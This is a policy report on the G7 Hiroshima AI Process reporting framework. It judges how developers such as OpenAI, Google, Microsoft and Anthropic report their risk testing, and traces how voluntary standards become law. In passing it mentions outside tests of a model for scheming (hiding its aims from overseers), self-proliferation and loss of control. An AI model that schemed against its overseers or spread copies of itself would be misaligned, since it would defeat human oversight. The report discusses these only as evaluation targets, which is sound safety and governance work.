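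Investors could have more influence. One interviewee said that the framework could become a strong driving force if shareholders and institutional investors came to value it. The OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* describes investors as only beginning to treat trustworthy AI as material to a business. The most concrete evidence comes from NTT, whose representative told the November 2025 event that the company was receiving more enquiries from institutional investors and more requests for advice from global companies. NTT had also been giving talks about its AI governance, so its report may not have caused the increase, and the enquiries may not have led to investment.

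Customers can also give developers a reason to report. Some interviewees said that their reports help business clients to assess suppliers, and Salesforce has called such transparency a competitive advantage. Bogen and colleagues want governments in the Friends Group and large corporate users of AI to count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or provide funding. This could persuade developers that do not care about the brand to report, since most of them want large contracts. But there seems to be no public example of a government doing this. A government that tried would have to read the reports, because accepting any report would reward the thinnest as much as the most thorough.

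There is better evidence that attention from governments is a reason to report. NEC said it took part because it expected the framework to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views to influence the design. In May 2025, Japan passed an AI law that emphasises transparency. A Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with that law, but Ema told companies that writing one could help them prepare. Japan's communications ministry also features the reporting companies on its website.

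The distribution of reports by country also suggests that government promotion encourages reporting. Japan started the Hiroshima process and supplied more first-round reports than any other country. France had no reports in the first round and ten in the second, after the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency. This doesn't prove that the French government's promotion caused the increase, since the simpler questionnaire appeared at the same time. But that questionnaire was available everywhere, and no other country gained more than two reports. Italy is a counterexample, because its G7 presidency in 2024 led no Italian organisations to report.

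Government promotion has so far been better at increasing the number of reports than at securing the most important ones. For example, Mistral, France's best-known model developer, had not reported six months after its pledge.

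## What the reports say and how far they can be checked

Most first-round reports describe policies and procedures in general terms and give few results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all answered the OECD's question about testing, but none included a result showing how dangerous a model was. Most of what they wrote summarises or points to documents they had already published. Outsiders can check some of it, particularly where a company names the people who tested its models.

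### Five tests of a meaningful report

Whether a report is meaningful depends on what the reader needs it for. To judge how well a developer manages risk, a reader needs a report in which the developer does five things:

1. It describes practices it already follows and labels plans as plans.
2. It explains its methods in enough detail for a specialist to see how they work.
3. It gives results or numbers.
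4. It names anyone outside the company who checked the work.
5. It states what has changed since last time.

Suppose a company writes that it takes biological risks seriously and intends to strengthen its evaluations. That sentence fails all five tests. It would do much better to write that two named laboratories had asked its new model and the previous one the same 200 questions about handling viruses, and that the score had risen from 40% to 65%.

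The tests closely follow what Bogen and colleagues found missing from the first round or recommended adding. They are demanding for a voluntary questionnaire, and a company can have a good reason to fail one. For example, publishing exactly which weapon-making steps a model can explain might help someone make a weapon. The tests also apply only to the reports, so a company that evaluates its models well can still fail by describing the work badly.

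### Two studies of the first round

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers the 20 organisations that had reported by then, and the OECD presents the findings as preliminary. OECD staff later wrote that the analysis covered all 25 first-round reports, but the last five arrived after it was published.

The findings are mostly favourable. The OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools for understanding how models behave. It also found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole. Its summary of the analysis describes a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency".

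That is a lot to conclude from 20 organisations that chose to publish reports. The finding about larger firms is also less reliable than it looks, because the OECD does not verify submissions. It could see which companies described advanced practices but not which ones had them, and large companies have more staff to write the descriptions.

Hersey (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. He also noticed an emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. Some of what companies reported under a voluntary code may therefore be work they were doing to comply with binding law.

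The second study is by Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people, and interviewed people who had helped to design the framework and others from civil society and major developers and deployers. Earlier studies had concentrated on organisations that reported, but Bogen and colleagues deliberately included some that had not, along with people who might read the reports. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, so its results are probably a better guide to what readers want than to what companies think.

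Both studies come from organisations with a stake in the subject. The OECD was assessing a framework that it built and runs. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports. One of the study's ten authors had also moved to Amazon's cloud computing business by the time the study was published. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The study is critical enough to make this believable, although its harshest passage, on model developers, does not name any company.

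### Long reports with few results

A report's length was a poor guide to its content. Bogen and colleagues counted 17 pages or fewer in half of the 24 reports. All nine Japanese reports had between 10 and 18 pages. Microsoft's report was the longest, at 60 pages. TELUS Digital wrote the second longest, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

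The reports also differ in scope and perspective. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two roles or took some other approach. A reader comparing how two companies test their models may therefore find a corporate policy in one report and an account of a single product in the other.

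A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other websites. Some used them to add detail to an answer, but others gave a link instead of an answer. About a third also referred readers back to earlier answers in the same report, partly because the questions overlapped.

Most organisations failed the first test because they did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they were planning or piloting. They also did poorly on the third test. Many described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show whether these worked.

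Bogen and colleagues found that weaknesses varied by type of organisation. Telecommunications and IT services companies described their ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews thoroughly, but wrote little about dangers specific to the most advanced models. This is understandable for companies that mainly use other people's models. Small developers tended to describe their testing in detail but their governance only briefly, and some mixed useful information with advertising.

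Developers of general-purpose models had the most to report on dangerous capabilities, but they often relied on documents they had published elsewhere and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and instead "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems", directing readers to documents whose contents the companies control. Bogen and colleagues also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that the companies were reusing material they had prepared for other disclosure schemes.

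### What four developers wrote about dangerous capabilities

The Code's list of risks to test for mainly covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The table applies the five tests to what four developers wrote in April 2025 about identifying risks and testing models.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in use | Yes, with examples from two models | Yes, alongside steps it "may" take | Yes, with plans marked as plans | Only through links |
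| Method | In outline | In some detail | In detail, but mostly for other risks | Only through links |
| Results | None | None | None | None |
| Outside check | Names four testers | Describes testers without naming them | Describes testers without naming them | Only through links |
| Changes | None described | Few | Some, but for other risks | None described |

The fifth test is a little unfair to reports from the first round, since they had no earlier reports to be compared with. But companies could have described what they had changed over the previous year, as Microsoft did.

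OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the most specific information about outside testing. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, which means hiding its real aims from the people overseeing it. METR tested how well o1 could carry out tasks and AI research on its own.

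These are checkable facts about models that the public could use, but they describe the amount of testing rather than its results. OpenAI reports how many languages the testers spoke, but not whether it delayed or changed GPT-4o because of the testers' work. For findings, it refers readers to the system cards it publishes with major new models. These include outside testers' results "where possible and relevant".

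OpenAI also says that a model it rates "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model it rates "Critical" needs them before development continues. OpenAI does not say in its answer how capable a model must be to receive either rating.

Google gives a better account of how its tests are supposed to work. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google runs "early warning evaluations" meant to alert staff if a model might reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. During the tests, Google gives the model extra tools and software, because other people may later do the same and make it more capable.

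Another developer could learn something from this, but Google does not explain in these answers how it sets the alert level, how often it runs the tests or whether any model has triggered an alert. In its answer on testing, Google gives self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), cyberattacks, child safety and persuasion as examples of what it tests for. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons there, although the Code lists weapons first.

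Google gives the testing of Gemini 1.5 as its example of outside testing. Subject experts and a government body designed their own tests, and some groups worked full time while others spent one or two days a week. Google does not name any of the testers. It also discusses Gemini 2.0 in its answers, so it had already released a newer model.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities that Microsoft tracks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft can release a model, with appropriate safeguards, if it rates the risk as low or medium. A model with a higher rating needs further review and protection, and Microsoft commits to pausing development if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently. Microsoft's answer does not give any model's rating.

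Microsoft describes its automated testing for harmful content in much more detail. One AI model simulates a hostile user to provoke the system under test, and another assesses the resulting conversations using instructions from human experts. Microsoft then compares these assessments with people's. A specialist could imitate this method, and Microsoft has publicly released a related testing tool. Microsoft's examples cover hateful, violent and sexual content, election information, and copyrighted material such as song lyrics, but they do not show how the company would test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

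Microsoft also comes closest to passing the fifth test, because it explains that it added election information and copyrighted material to its automated tests in 2024. It separates its plans from current practice by introducing them with "looking ahead". It also acknowledges that methods for evaluating generative AI are still immature and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real conditions, which helps readers avoid giving good benchmark scores too much weight.

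In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the company's Transparency Hub. The three exceptions are the "yes" about incident reports and the answers about staff training and how Anthropic tells users that they are dealing with an AI system. The hub contains relevant information, almost none of which appears in the report itself. In a PDF copy of the hub, for example, Anthropic lists tests for deception, advice from outside experts and evaluations by independent organisations among its ways of identifying risks.

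### What the reports add to the companies' own documents

Under action 3 of the Code, organisations should publish information on each new release. The OECD asked them whether they publish this information elsewhere, since the Hiroshima reports were not meant to provide it. The companies' system cards are therefore the documents to compare with action 3.

Anthropic answered that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, and that all the information listed in the question is publicly available. This is a broad claim, since the list includes risks to human rights, harmful bias, privacy and the results of red-teaming. Readers can check it against the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, to which Anthropic refers them. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it "typically" publishes cards for significant releases that advance the frontier of capabilities or present new risks. Action 3 covers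 all significant new releases, so a company could follow OpenAI's policy and still publish less than the Code calls for.

Neither company answered the question in full. The OECD asked how often they update such documents, and neither gave an interval. It also asked about the sources of training data. OpenAI replied that it discloses these at a high level to balance the value of disclosure against the protection of trade secrets. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub.

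The 2025 reports added little about dangerous capabilities to what the companies had already published. OpenAI cited the GPT-4o system card for its figures on external testers and linked to a dozen system cards and addenda. Google and Microsoft mainly summarised their existing safety frameworks. A few details may have been new to most readers, such as Anthropic's statement that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models.

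The reports still save time for someone who does not know where to look. OpenAI, for instance, explains in one paragraph who reviews its launches. A group of senior leaders examines the safety evaluations and makes recommendations to management, a committee of the board oversees risk decisions, and a joint board with Microsoft reviews some releases. A business customer comparing suppliers might find this more convenient than several long system cards.

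Anthropic's use of links is defensible. Under the Code, companies should keep their public information up to date, which is easier on a website than in a form they submit once a year. In the current version of its hub, *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic marks which sections relate to the Hiroshima Code and which to other commitments, so one text can serve several schemes.

But the same page now mentions a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law that did not exist when Anthropic submitted its report in April 2025, so the report's links no longer lead to the text Anthropic cited. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if only by copying text from elsewhere, and add links for further detail. This would take Anthropic little extra effort and make its reports comparable from year to year.

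### Who could confirm the answers

Outsiders can check some of the companies' statements immediately, such as a claim that a system card exists. Statements about named testers are the next easiest to check. If OpenAI had invented or exaggerated METR's work on o1, METR could say so publicly, and OpenAI would risk serious embarrassment. Google and Microsoft took less risk because they did not name their experts, so readers do not know whom to ask.

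Other statements are almost impossible to check from outside. OpenAI reports that an independent auditor examines its security at least once a year, but it does not name the auditor or summarise the findings. It also says it has a team that watches for insider threats and restricts access to unreleased model weights. Microsoft states that its central red team is independent of its product teams. These statements may be true, but readers have to trust the companies unless an employee contradicts them.

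OpenAI's answer on incidents has a similar weakness. The company says it shares information "when appropriate" with customers, partners and researchers, makes legally required disclosures, and publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact. It does not define an incident or state how many it has disclosed. Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise to share information "when appropriate", because OpenAI decides what is appropriate.

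Even when a report names outside testers, they confirm only part of it. METR and Apollo examined particular models for particular abilities. They did not check whether OpenAI trains its staff properly or whether senior leaders take test results seriously before a launch. Checking those things would require something closer to the audits behind ISO 14001 certificates. Bogen and colleagues make the more modest proposal that companies identify any audited parts of a report and give the auditor's findings. This would cost little for companies that already pay for audits, and readers would know which answers rest on the company's word alone.

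### The second round

The OECD has not yet published its full analysis of the second round, but its staff have begun to release early findings. No one seems to have published a comparison of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft answered in the two rounds.

The early findings are more precise than those from the first round. The OECD found that 16 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents described how they deal with agents throughout a system's life, and the other ten did not. Such gaps were hard to see in the first round, when an organisation could write a page without revealing that it had no particular practice.

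Some of the new answers are also specific enough to be useful. One firm with fewer than ten employees said it checks which other tools and systems each AI tool can reach and "what it could do without human action", a sensible procedure that another small firm could copy. But the figures still count what organisations report about themselves, and do not show whether their practices find any risks.

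The second round is the first proper chance to apply the test about changes. OpenAI's first Hiroshima report shows why the test matters. It appeared on 15 April 2025, the same day OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The report cites the framework several times but does not mention that it had changed, even in the answer to a question about when the company updates its policies.

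The companies' own documents have changed considerably since then, and an informative second report would explain the most important changes. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The first-round answers left out events like this, in which a model approached a danger that the company had defined in advance and the company responded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets out tiers of risk for harmful manipulation and loss of control, in addition to cyberattacks and weapons.

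The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for published risk reports and sets rules for how outside reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews contain. Microsoft has set up an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to help test its systems, according to its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Both are relevant to the test about outside checks. If a Hiroshima report only mentioned these new arrangements, it would show only that a policy exists. It would be a clear improvement on either company's 2025 answers if it named the reviewers and described what they found.

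### How other evaluators score the same companies

Two independent indices suggest that a company's Hiroshima report is a poor guide to how open or careful the company is. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads in five of six areas, partly because it is relatively transparent. Yet its first Hiroshima report was among the thinnest. OpenAI leads in the remaining area, risk assessment, because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a variety of outside testers. Its Hiroshima report does reflect this strength, because it was the only one of the four to name its testers in the answers on testing.

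Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index without ever submitting a Hiroshima report. Because the index also rewards disclosure, a company that tests carefully but publishes little will probably get a lower grade than it deserves.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the research centre CRFM at Stanford University, scores developers on individual items of information about their models. One item in the December 2025 edition is how a developer acquires its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for this item. OpenAI had disclosed that it used public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic one point for a fuller description. Anthropic gave the date of its web data, explained how its web crawler works, and said that it used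 paid contractors and took user data only from users who had agreed to this.

This item illustrates what the Hiroshima framework lacks, though a single item cannot show which company is more transparent overall. Stanford's researchers checked both companies' documents against the same narrow question, quoted the relevant passages and published a score that anyone can dispute. In the Hiroshima reports, OpenAI covered the same subject in two sentences about general information and trade secrets, and Anthropic gave a link. A reader would not have guessed from these answers that Anthropic had disclosed more.

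### Learning instead of grading

Defenders of the framework can reply that these tests and scores miss its purpose, which is partly to help organisations learn from one another. Bogen and colleagues point out that the framework was designed to document and compare approaches, not to measure how well they work, so it naturally produced broad descriptions. On this view, a company that reads how Google organises its early warning tests and adopts something similar has gained what the framework was meant to provide, even if Google published no results.

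The interviews in Tokyo provided some evidence that organisations benefit from preparing a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that an organisation with immature processes may improve them, while one with established processes mainly gets a chance to reflect and coordinate.

The evidence is weaker on whether organisations changed anything as a result. Bogen and colleagues asked people who had submitted reports whether the process had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies, and whether other organisations' reports were useful for shaping internal policies. They do not publish how many people gave each answer to either question. They conclude that organisations see the framework as a way to find out how others manage risk, but an organisation can value such information without acting on it.

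Even if the reports are meant to help developers learn from one another, most of the five tests still matter. A developer that wants to copy a competitor's testing needs to know how the method works, whether the competitor really uses it, and what has changed with experience. Those are three of the five tests. The developer would also be more willing to adopt a method if it knew that the method had found real problems, so results matter too. Only the test about outside checks is mainly for readers who distrust the company.

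The first round had no official scores, but the reports still contained few admissions that safeguards had failed. This weakens the better argument against grading, which is that companies may be more honest when nobody is scoring them, since a developer is unlikely to volunteer a failure that would lower its ranking. In their answers on testing, neither OpenAI nor Google described an evaluation that went wrong or a release that it stopped. Bogen and colleagues found more generally that the reports make it hard to understand the difficulties organisations face in carrying out their policies.

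Companies have other reasons to keep quiet about failures, including lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors. If the aim is to help developers learn from one another's mistakes, a confidential exchange like the 2024 pilot might work better than public reports. The public framework needs to offer outside readers something else, including results for the most capable models.

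## How voluntary standards have turned into law

Governments can also require AI developers by law to disclose test results, as the EU and California now do to some extent. Voluntary standards have often come before such laws. Lawyers say soft law "hardens" when its contents become binding. This has happened to several OECD and EU standards, though the EU has since sharply cut back one of the resulting laws. The Hiroshima Code has shown little sign of hardening so far, and the main promises AI developers made in 2026 do not depend on it.

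### Routes into law, and the case that voluntary codes delay it

Voluntary standards become law most directly when legislators copy from them. Legislators who need a definition or a list of duties can take one that many governments have already accepted, which saves time and makes the law easier for foreign companies to follow.

Courts and customers can also make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions, using the UN Guiding Principles and other soft law to work out how much care Dutch law requires of a company. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, and few parts makers could afford to lose either company as a customer.

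A voluntary scheme can also lead to a law by failing. If a government asks companies to do something and later finds that few did, opponents of a law lose their best argument, that companies will act without one.

Critics argue instead that governments use voluntary codes to put off binding rules. A minister under pressure can announce a code, and companies can then cite it when they lobby against a bill. In June 2026, when the MNE Guidelines were 50 years old, more than 100 human rights and environmental organisations wrote to OECD governments asking them to adopt and enforce binding measures against corporate abuses, according to FIDH's *OECD Member States must show greater ambition* (2026).

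A voluntary code can both delay a law and lead to one, since it may hold off legislation for ten years and then supply its wording. A code is more likely to be a step towards law if the government sets a target and a date in advance, promises to legislate if companies miss the target, and publishes the results. The case that a code delays law is stronger if there is no target, or if ministers cite the code when they drop a bill. The best evidence would come from comparing countries that adopted a code with similar countries that did not, but this is rarely possible for OECD standards because nearly all rich democracies adopt them together.

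### The OECD Privacy Guidelines

The 1980 Privacy Guidelines set out eight principles, including that organisations should collect personal data lawfully, state what it is for, keep it accurate, and let people see and correct it. From the start, the OECD Council asked members to take these principles into account in their own legislation. Governments also had a commercial motive, because they worried that clashing national laws would stop data from crossing borders. The OECD described privacy and the free flow of information as "fundamental but competing values".

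Some privacy laws clearly borrowed from the OECD Guidelines. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD recommendation in its preamble. The judge Michael Kirby had chaired the OECD's drafting group while heading the Australian commission that proposed the law. In Canada, a standards body published a voluntary privacy code in 1996 that drew on the Guidelines. Four years later, Parliament attached the code to a new private-sector privacy law, which made it mandatory for companies.

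The OECD's 2011 review, *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, found that the Guidelines had influenced national laws and model codes in member and non-member countries. In a later review, begun in 2018, the OECD called the influence significant. The OECD was judging its own work both times, but the Australian and Canadian examples support its conclusion.

Some national privacy laws predate the Guidelines, however. Sweden passed one in 1973, West Germany in 1977 and France in 1978, so the OECD was partly writing down what some of its members already required. Later laws also had other causes. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on data protection in 1981, and from 1995 the EU restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Governments that legislated after that may have cared more about trade with Europe than about the OECD.

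The Privacy Projects' *OECD Privacy Guidelines* compares the Guidelines' influence in Australia, Canada, Japan, Spain and the United States. Of these countries, the United States least fits the pattern of voluntary standards becoming law. It accepted the Guidelines in 1980 and encouraged companies to endorse them, but forty years later it still had no general privacy law for the private sector. Critics of voluntary codes would expect this result, although Congress might have been just as slow without the Guidelines.

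### Due diligence laws in France, Germany and the EU

France turned the due diligence recommended in the MNE Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles into a legal duty in 2017. Public pressure had grown after a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to identify the risks of serious harm in their own operations and among their regular suppliers, act on those risks, track the results and give people a way to report concerns.

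Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a French court to enforce the law. In December 2023, after a trade union sued, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk map, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. A National Contact Point could only have recommended the change.

Germany made human rights due diligence a legal duty after companies missed a voluntary target. In 2016 the government set a target that at least half of companies with more than 500 employees should have due diligence in place by 2020. The coalition that took office in 2018 promised to legislate if voluntary action fell short. A government survey in 2020 found that only 13% to 17% of the companies met the standard, and parliament passed a supply chain law the following year. This is good evidence that voluntary schemes can do more than delay law, because the government had said in advance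 what would count as failure. But the scheme gave companies several years without binding duties, and the law did not apply until 2023.

The EU followed in 2024 with a directive that drew on the OECD's guidance on due diligence and refers to the guidance's six steps in its preamble. The directive originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

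The European Commission proposed cutting the directive back in February 2025, seven months after it came into force and before any company had to comply. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, attributes the proposal to complaints about the burden on companies and to the aim of making the EU more competitive. The final changes took effect on 18 March 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the directive now broadly covers EU companies with 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns for corporate accountability, reports that this reduced the directive's scope by 70%, leaving 2,907 companies, and that legislators also deleted compulsory climate plans. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the new rules into national law, according to Latham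 & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre still regards what remains as a landmark for corporate accountability. Very large companies will have a legal duty where they previously had only a recommendation. An American AI developer could be among them, since the test for foreign companies depends on EU turnover, not headcount.

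Even so, the directive would do little about the harm people most fear from AI. It covers a company's suppliers, but after the sale it covers mainly distribution, transport and storage. The MNE Guidelines also cover how people use a product, so a developer whose model helped someone carry out a cyberattack would be responsible for more under the voluntary Guidelines than under the directive.

Governments did not narrow the MNE Guidelines while the EU was narrowing its directive, possibly because the Guidelines burdened companies so little that few of them lobbied for changes.

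Law now also influences soft law. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) notes that the OECD's AI guidance matches each of its steps to provisions in about 20 other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the due diligence directive. Companies can use the voluntary guidance to organise their preparation for those laws.

### The EU's disinformation code

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed an EU code of practice on disinformation. Their promises included labelling political advertisements, closing fake accounts and helping researchers study disinformation. The European Commission had already warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory.

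The companies reported monthly before the 2019 European elections, and the Commission complained early on that they had left out the figures it needed to judge their progress. Its full assessment in 2020 found that companies applied the code inconsistently across countries, that signatories did not share definitions, and that there were no agreed measures of success. Readers of the first Hiroshima reports had similar difficulties.

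In response, the signatories agreed a stronger code in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Later that year the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate and to pay for a yearly independent audit. Platforms that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code under the Act, with effect from July. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments, and regulators can take the code into account when they judge whether a platform has done enough.

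Companies can still leave the code or reject parts of it. Twitter left in 2023, and Google said in early 2025 that it would not adopt the commitments on fact-checking. But companies that leave still have legal duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Act, partly because of its advertisement archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The 2018 code had covered both subjects.

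The voluntary period was fairly short, at four years from the code to the Act. It was also useful, because officials learned from the poor reports what a platform could leave out if nobody specified the figures it had to provide. The code's failure strengthened the case for legislation, but disinformation was only one of several reasons for the Act, which also covers illegal content and unsafe products.

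### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD AI Principles have influenced legislation most clearly through their definition of an AI system. The 2019 version describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The US Congress used almost the same words in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021, and the definition remains in the U.S. Code at 15 U.S.C. § 9401.

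The EU's final AI Act of 2024 closely follows the definition of AI that the OECD adopted in November 2023. Both texts refer to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. In the Act's preamble, legislators explain that they wanted to align the definition with the work of international organisations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques, which critics thought was too broad and would date quickly.

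The EU and the OECD probably borrowed from each other. The European Parliament put "explicit or implicit objectives" into its version of the Act in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted the phrase. The OECD was revising its definition while the EU was negotiating the Act, and many of the same governments took part in both discussions.

The American and European laws now contain different versions of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The American law uses the older version, which does not list "content" among a system's outputs, although generative AI is best known for producing text and images. The OECD can revise a recommendation in one Council meeting, but a statute keeps the old wording until legislators amend it.

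A definition is also the easiest part of a standard to copy, because it imposes no duties until a legislator attaches them. The definition's adoption does not show that governments will turn the rest of the OECD AI Principles, or the Hiroshima Code's eleven actions, into law.

### Is the Hiroshima Code hardening?

It is still early to expect the Code to lead to legislation. It turned three in October 2026, and Australia's privacy law came eight years after the OECD Guidelines. A better indication of whether it will is that the G7 never set a target for how many developers should follow the Code, or a date after which its members would legislate if too few did. Germany and the European Commission had both given companies a warning of this kind.

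Two sets of binding rules now cover many of the same topics as the G7 code. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU have had legal duties since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Companies can choose not to follow the code, but they must then show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to begin enforcing the duties in August 2026, with powers that include demanding information and recalling a model.

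California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

| | Hiroshima Code and reporting framework | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
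|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter rules above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main safety risks | A broad list, from weapons to bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
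| Results of risk assessments | Optional | A report to the EU's AI Office before release | A public summary with each new model from large developers |
| Outside evaluators | Encouraged | Expected for the most capable models, with exceptions | Large developers must disclose how far they used them |
| Serious incidents | Share information "as appropriate" | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
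| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that exaggerates its testing in a Hiroshima report might lose its place on the OECD's website, but California's attorney general can sue a large developer. Nobody checks each report in advance, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to.

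The Hiroshima Code is broader in other respects. SB 53 does not cover bias, privacy or copyright, and under the EU's code developers send most safety information to regulators, not the public. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) names public reporting as one of the main differences between the Hiroshima framework and the EU rules.

Neither law names the Hiroshima Code. The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when helping to draw up codes of practice. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. The Hiroshima Code could count under either phrase, but so could many other texts. The duty to publish a report with each new model resembles action 3, and the duty to have a risk framework resembles action 5. But leading developers had also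 promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, and several had already published their own, so the resemblance is not good evidence that legislators borrowed from the G7.

The best measure of the overlap with the EU rules comes from Ségerie and Salter's organisation, the French AI safety centre CeSIA. In June 2026 it compared version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire with the AI Act and the code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly, so about 46% of all the questions have at least a partial match.

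Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company can reuse evidence from its EU compliance work in its Hiroshima report. This would save effort and might make the reports more detailed. It also means that the law is shaping the voluntary reports rather than the reverse, as the MLex journalist who read the first round had noticed.

Governments could make the framework itself compulsory. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) urged G7 members to require AI organisations to report, through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. It also called for a council of governments, companies and others to assess the reports. Both measures would be needed, because a law that only required companies to fill in the form would bring in Meta and xAI, but Meta could comply with a page of links. When Canada's G7 presidency ended, the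 framework was still voluntary and nobody was assessing the reports.

Canada also provides the best evidence for the claim that voluntary codes delay binding law. Its government introduced a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, while a binding AI bill was before Parliament. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the code remained in place. By June, the new AI minister had said that Canada would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone. However, the code did not cause the bill to lapse, because an unrelated political crisis ended the session. The EU endorsed the Hiroshima Code and still passed the AI Act within a year. Domestic politics seems to have mattered much more than the Code in both places.

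### The pledges of 2026

Early in 2026, think tanks advising the G7 asked it to build on the Hiroshima process. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommended adding common risk indicators, peer review, and wider participation by developers, deployers and civil society. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire widened participation among companies that use AI, but the OECD did not add peer review.

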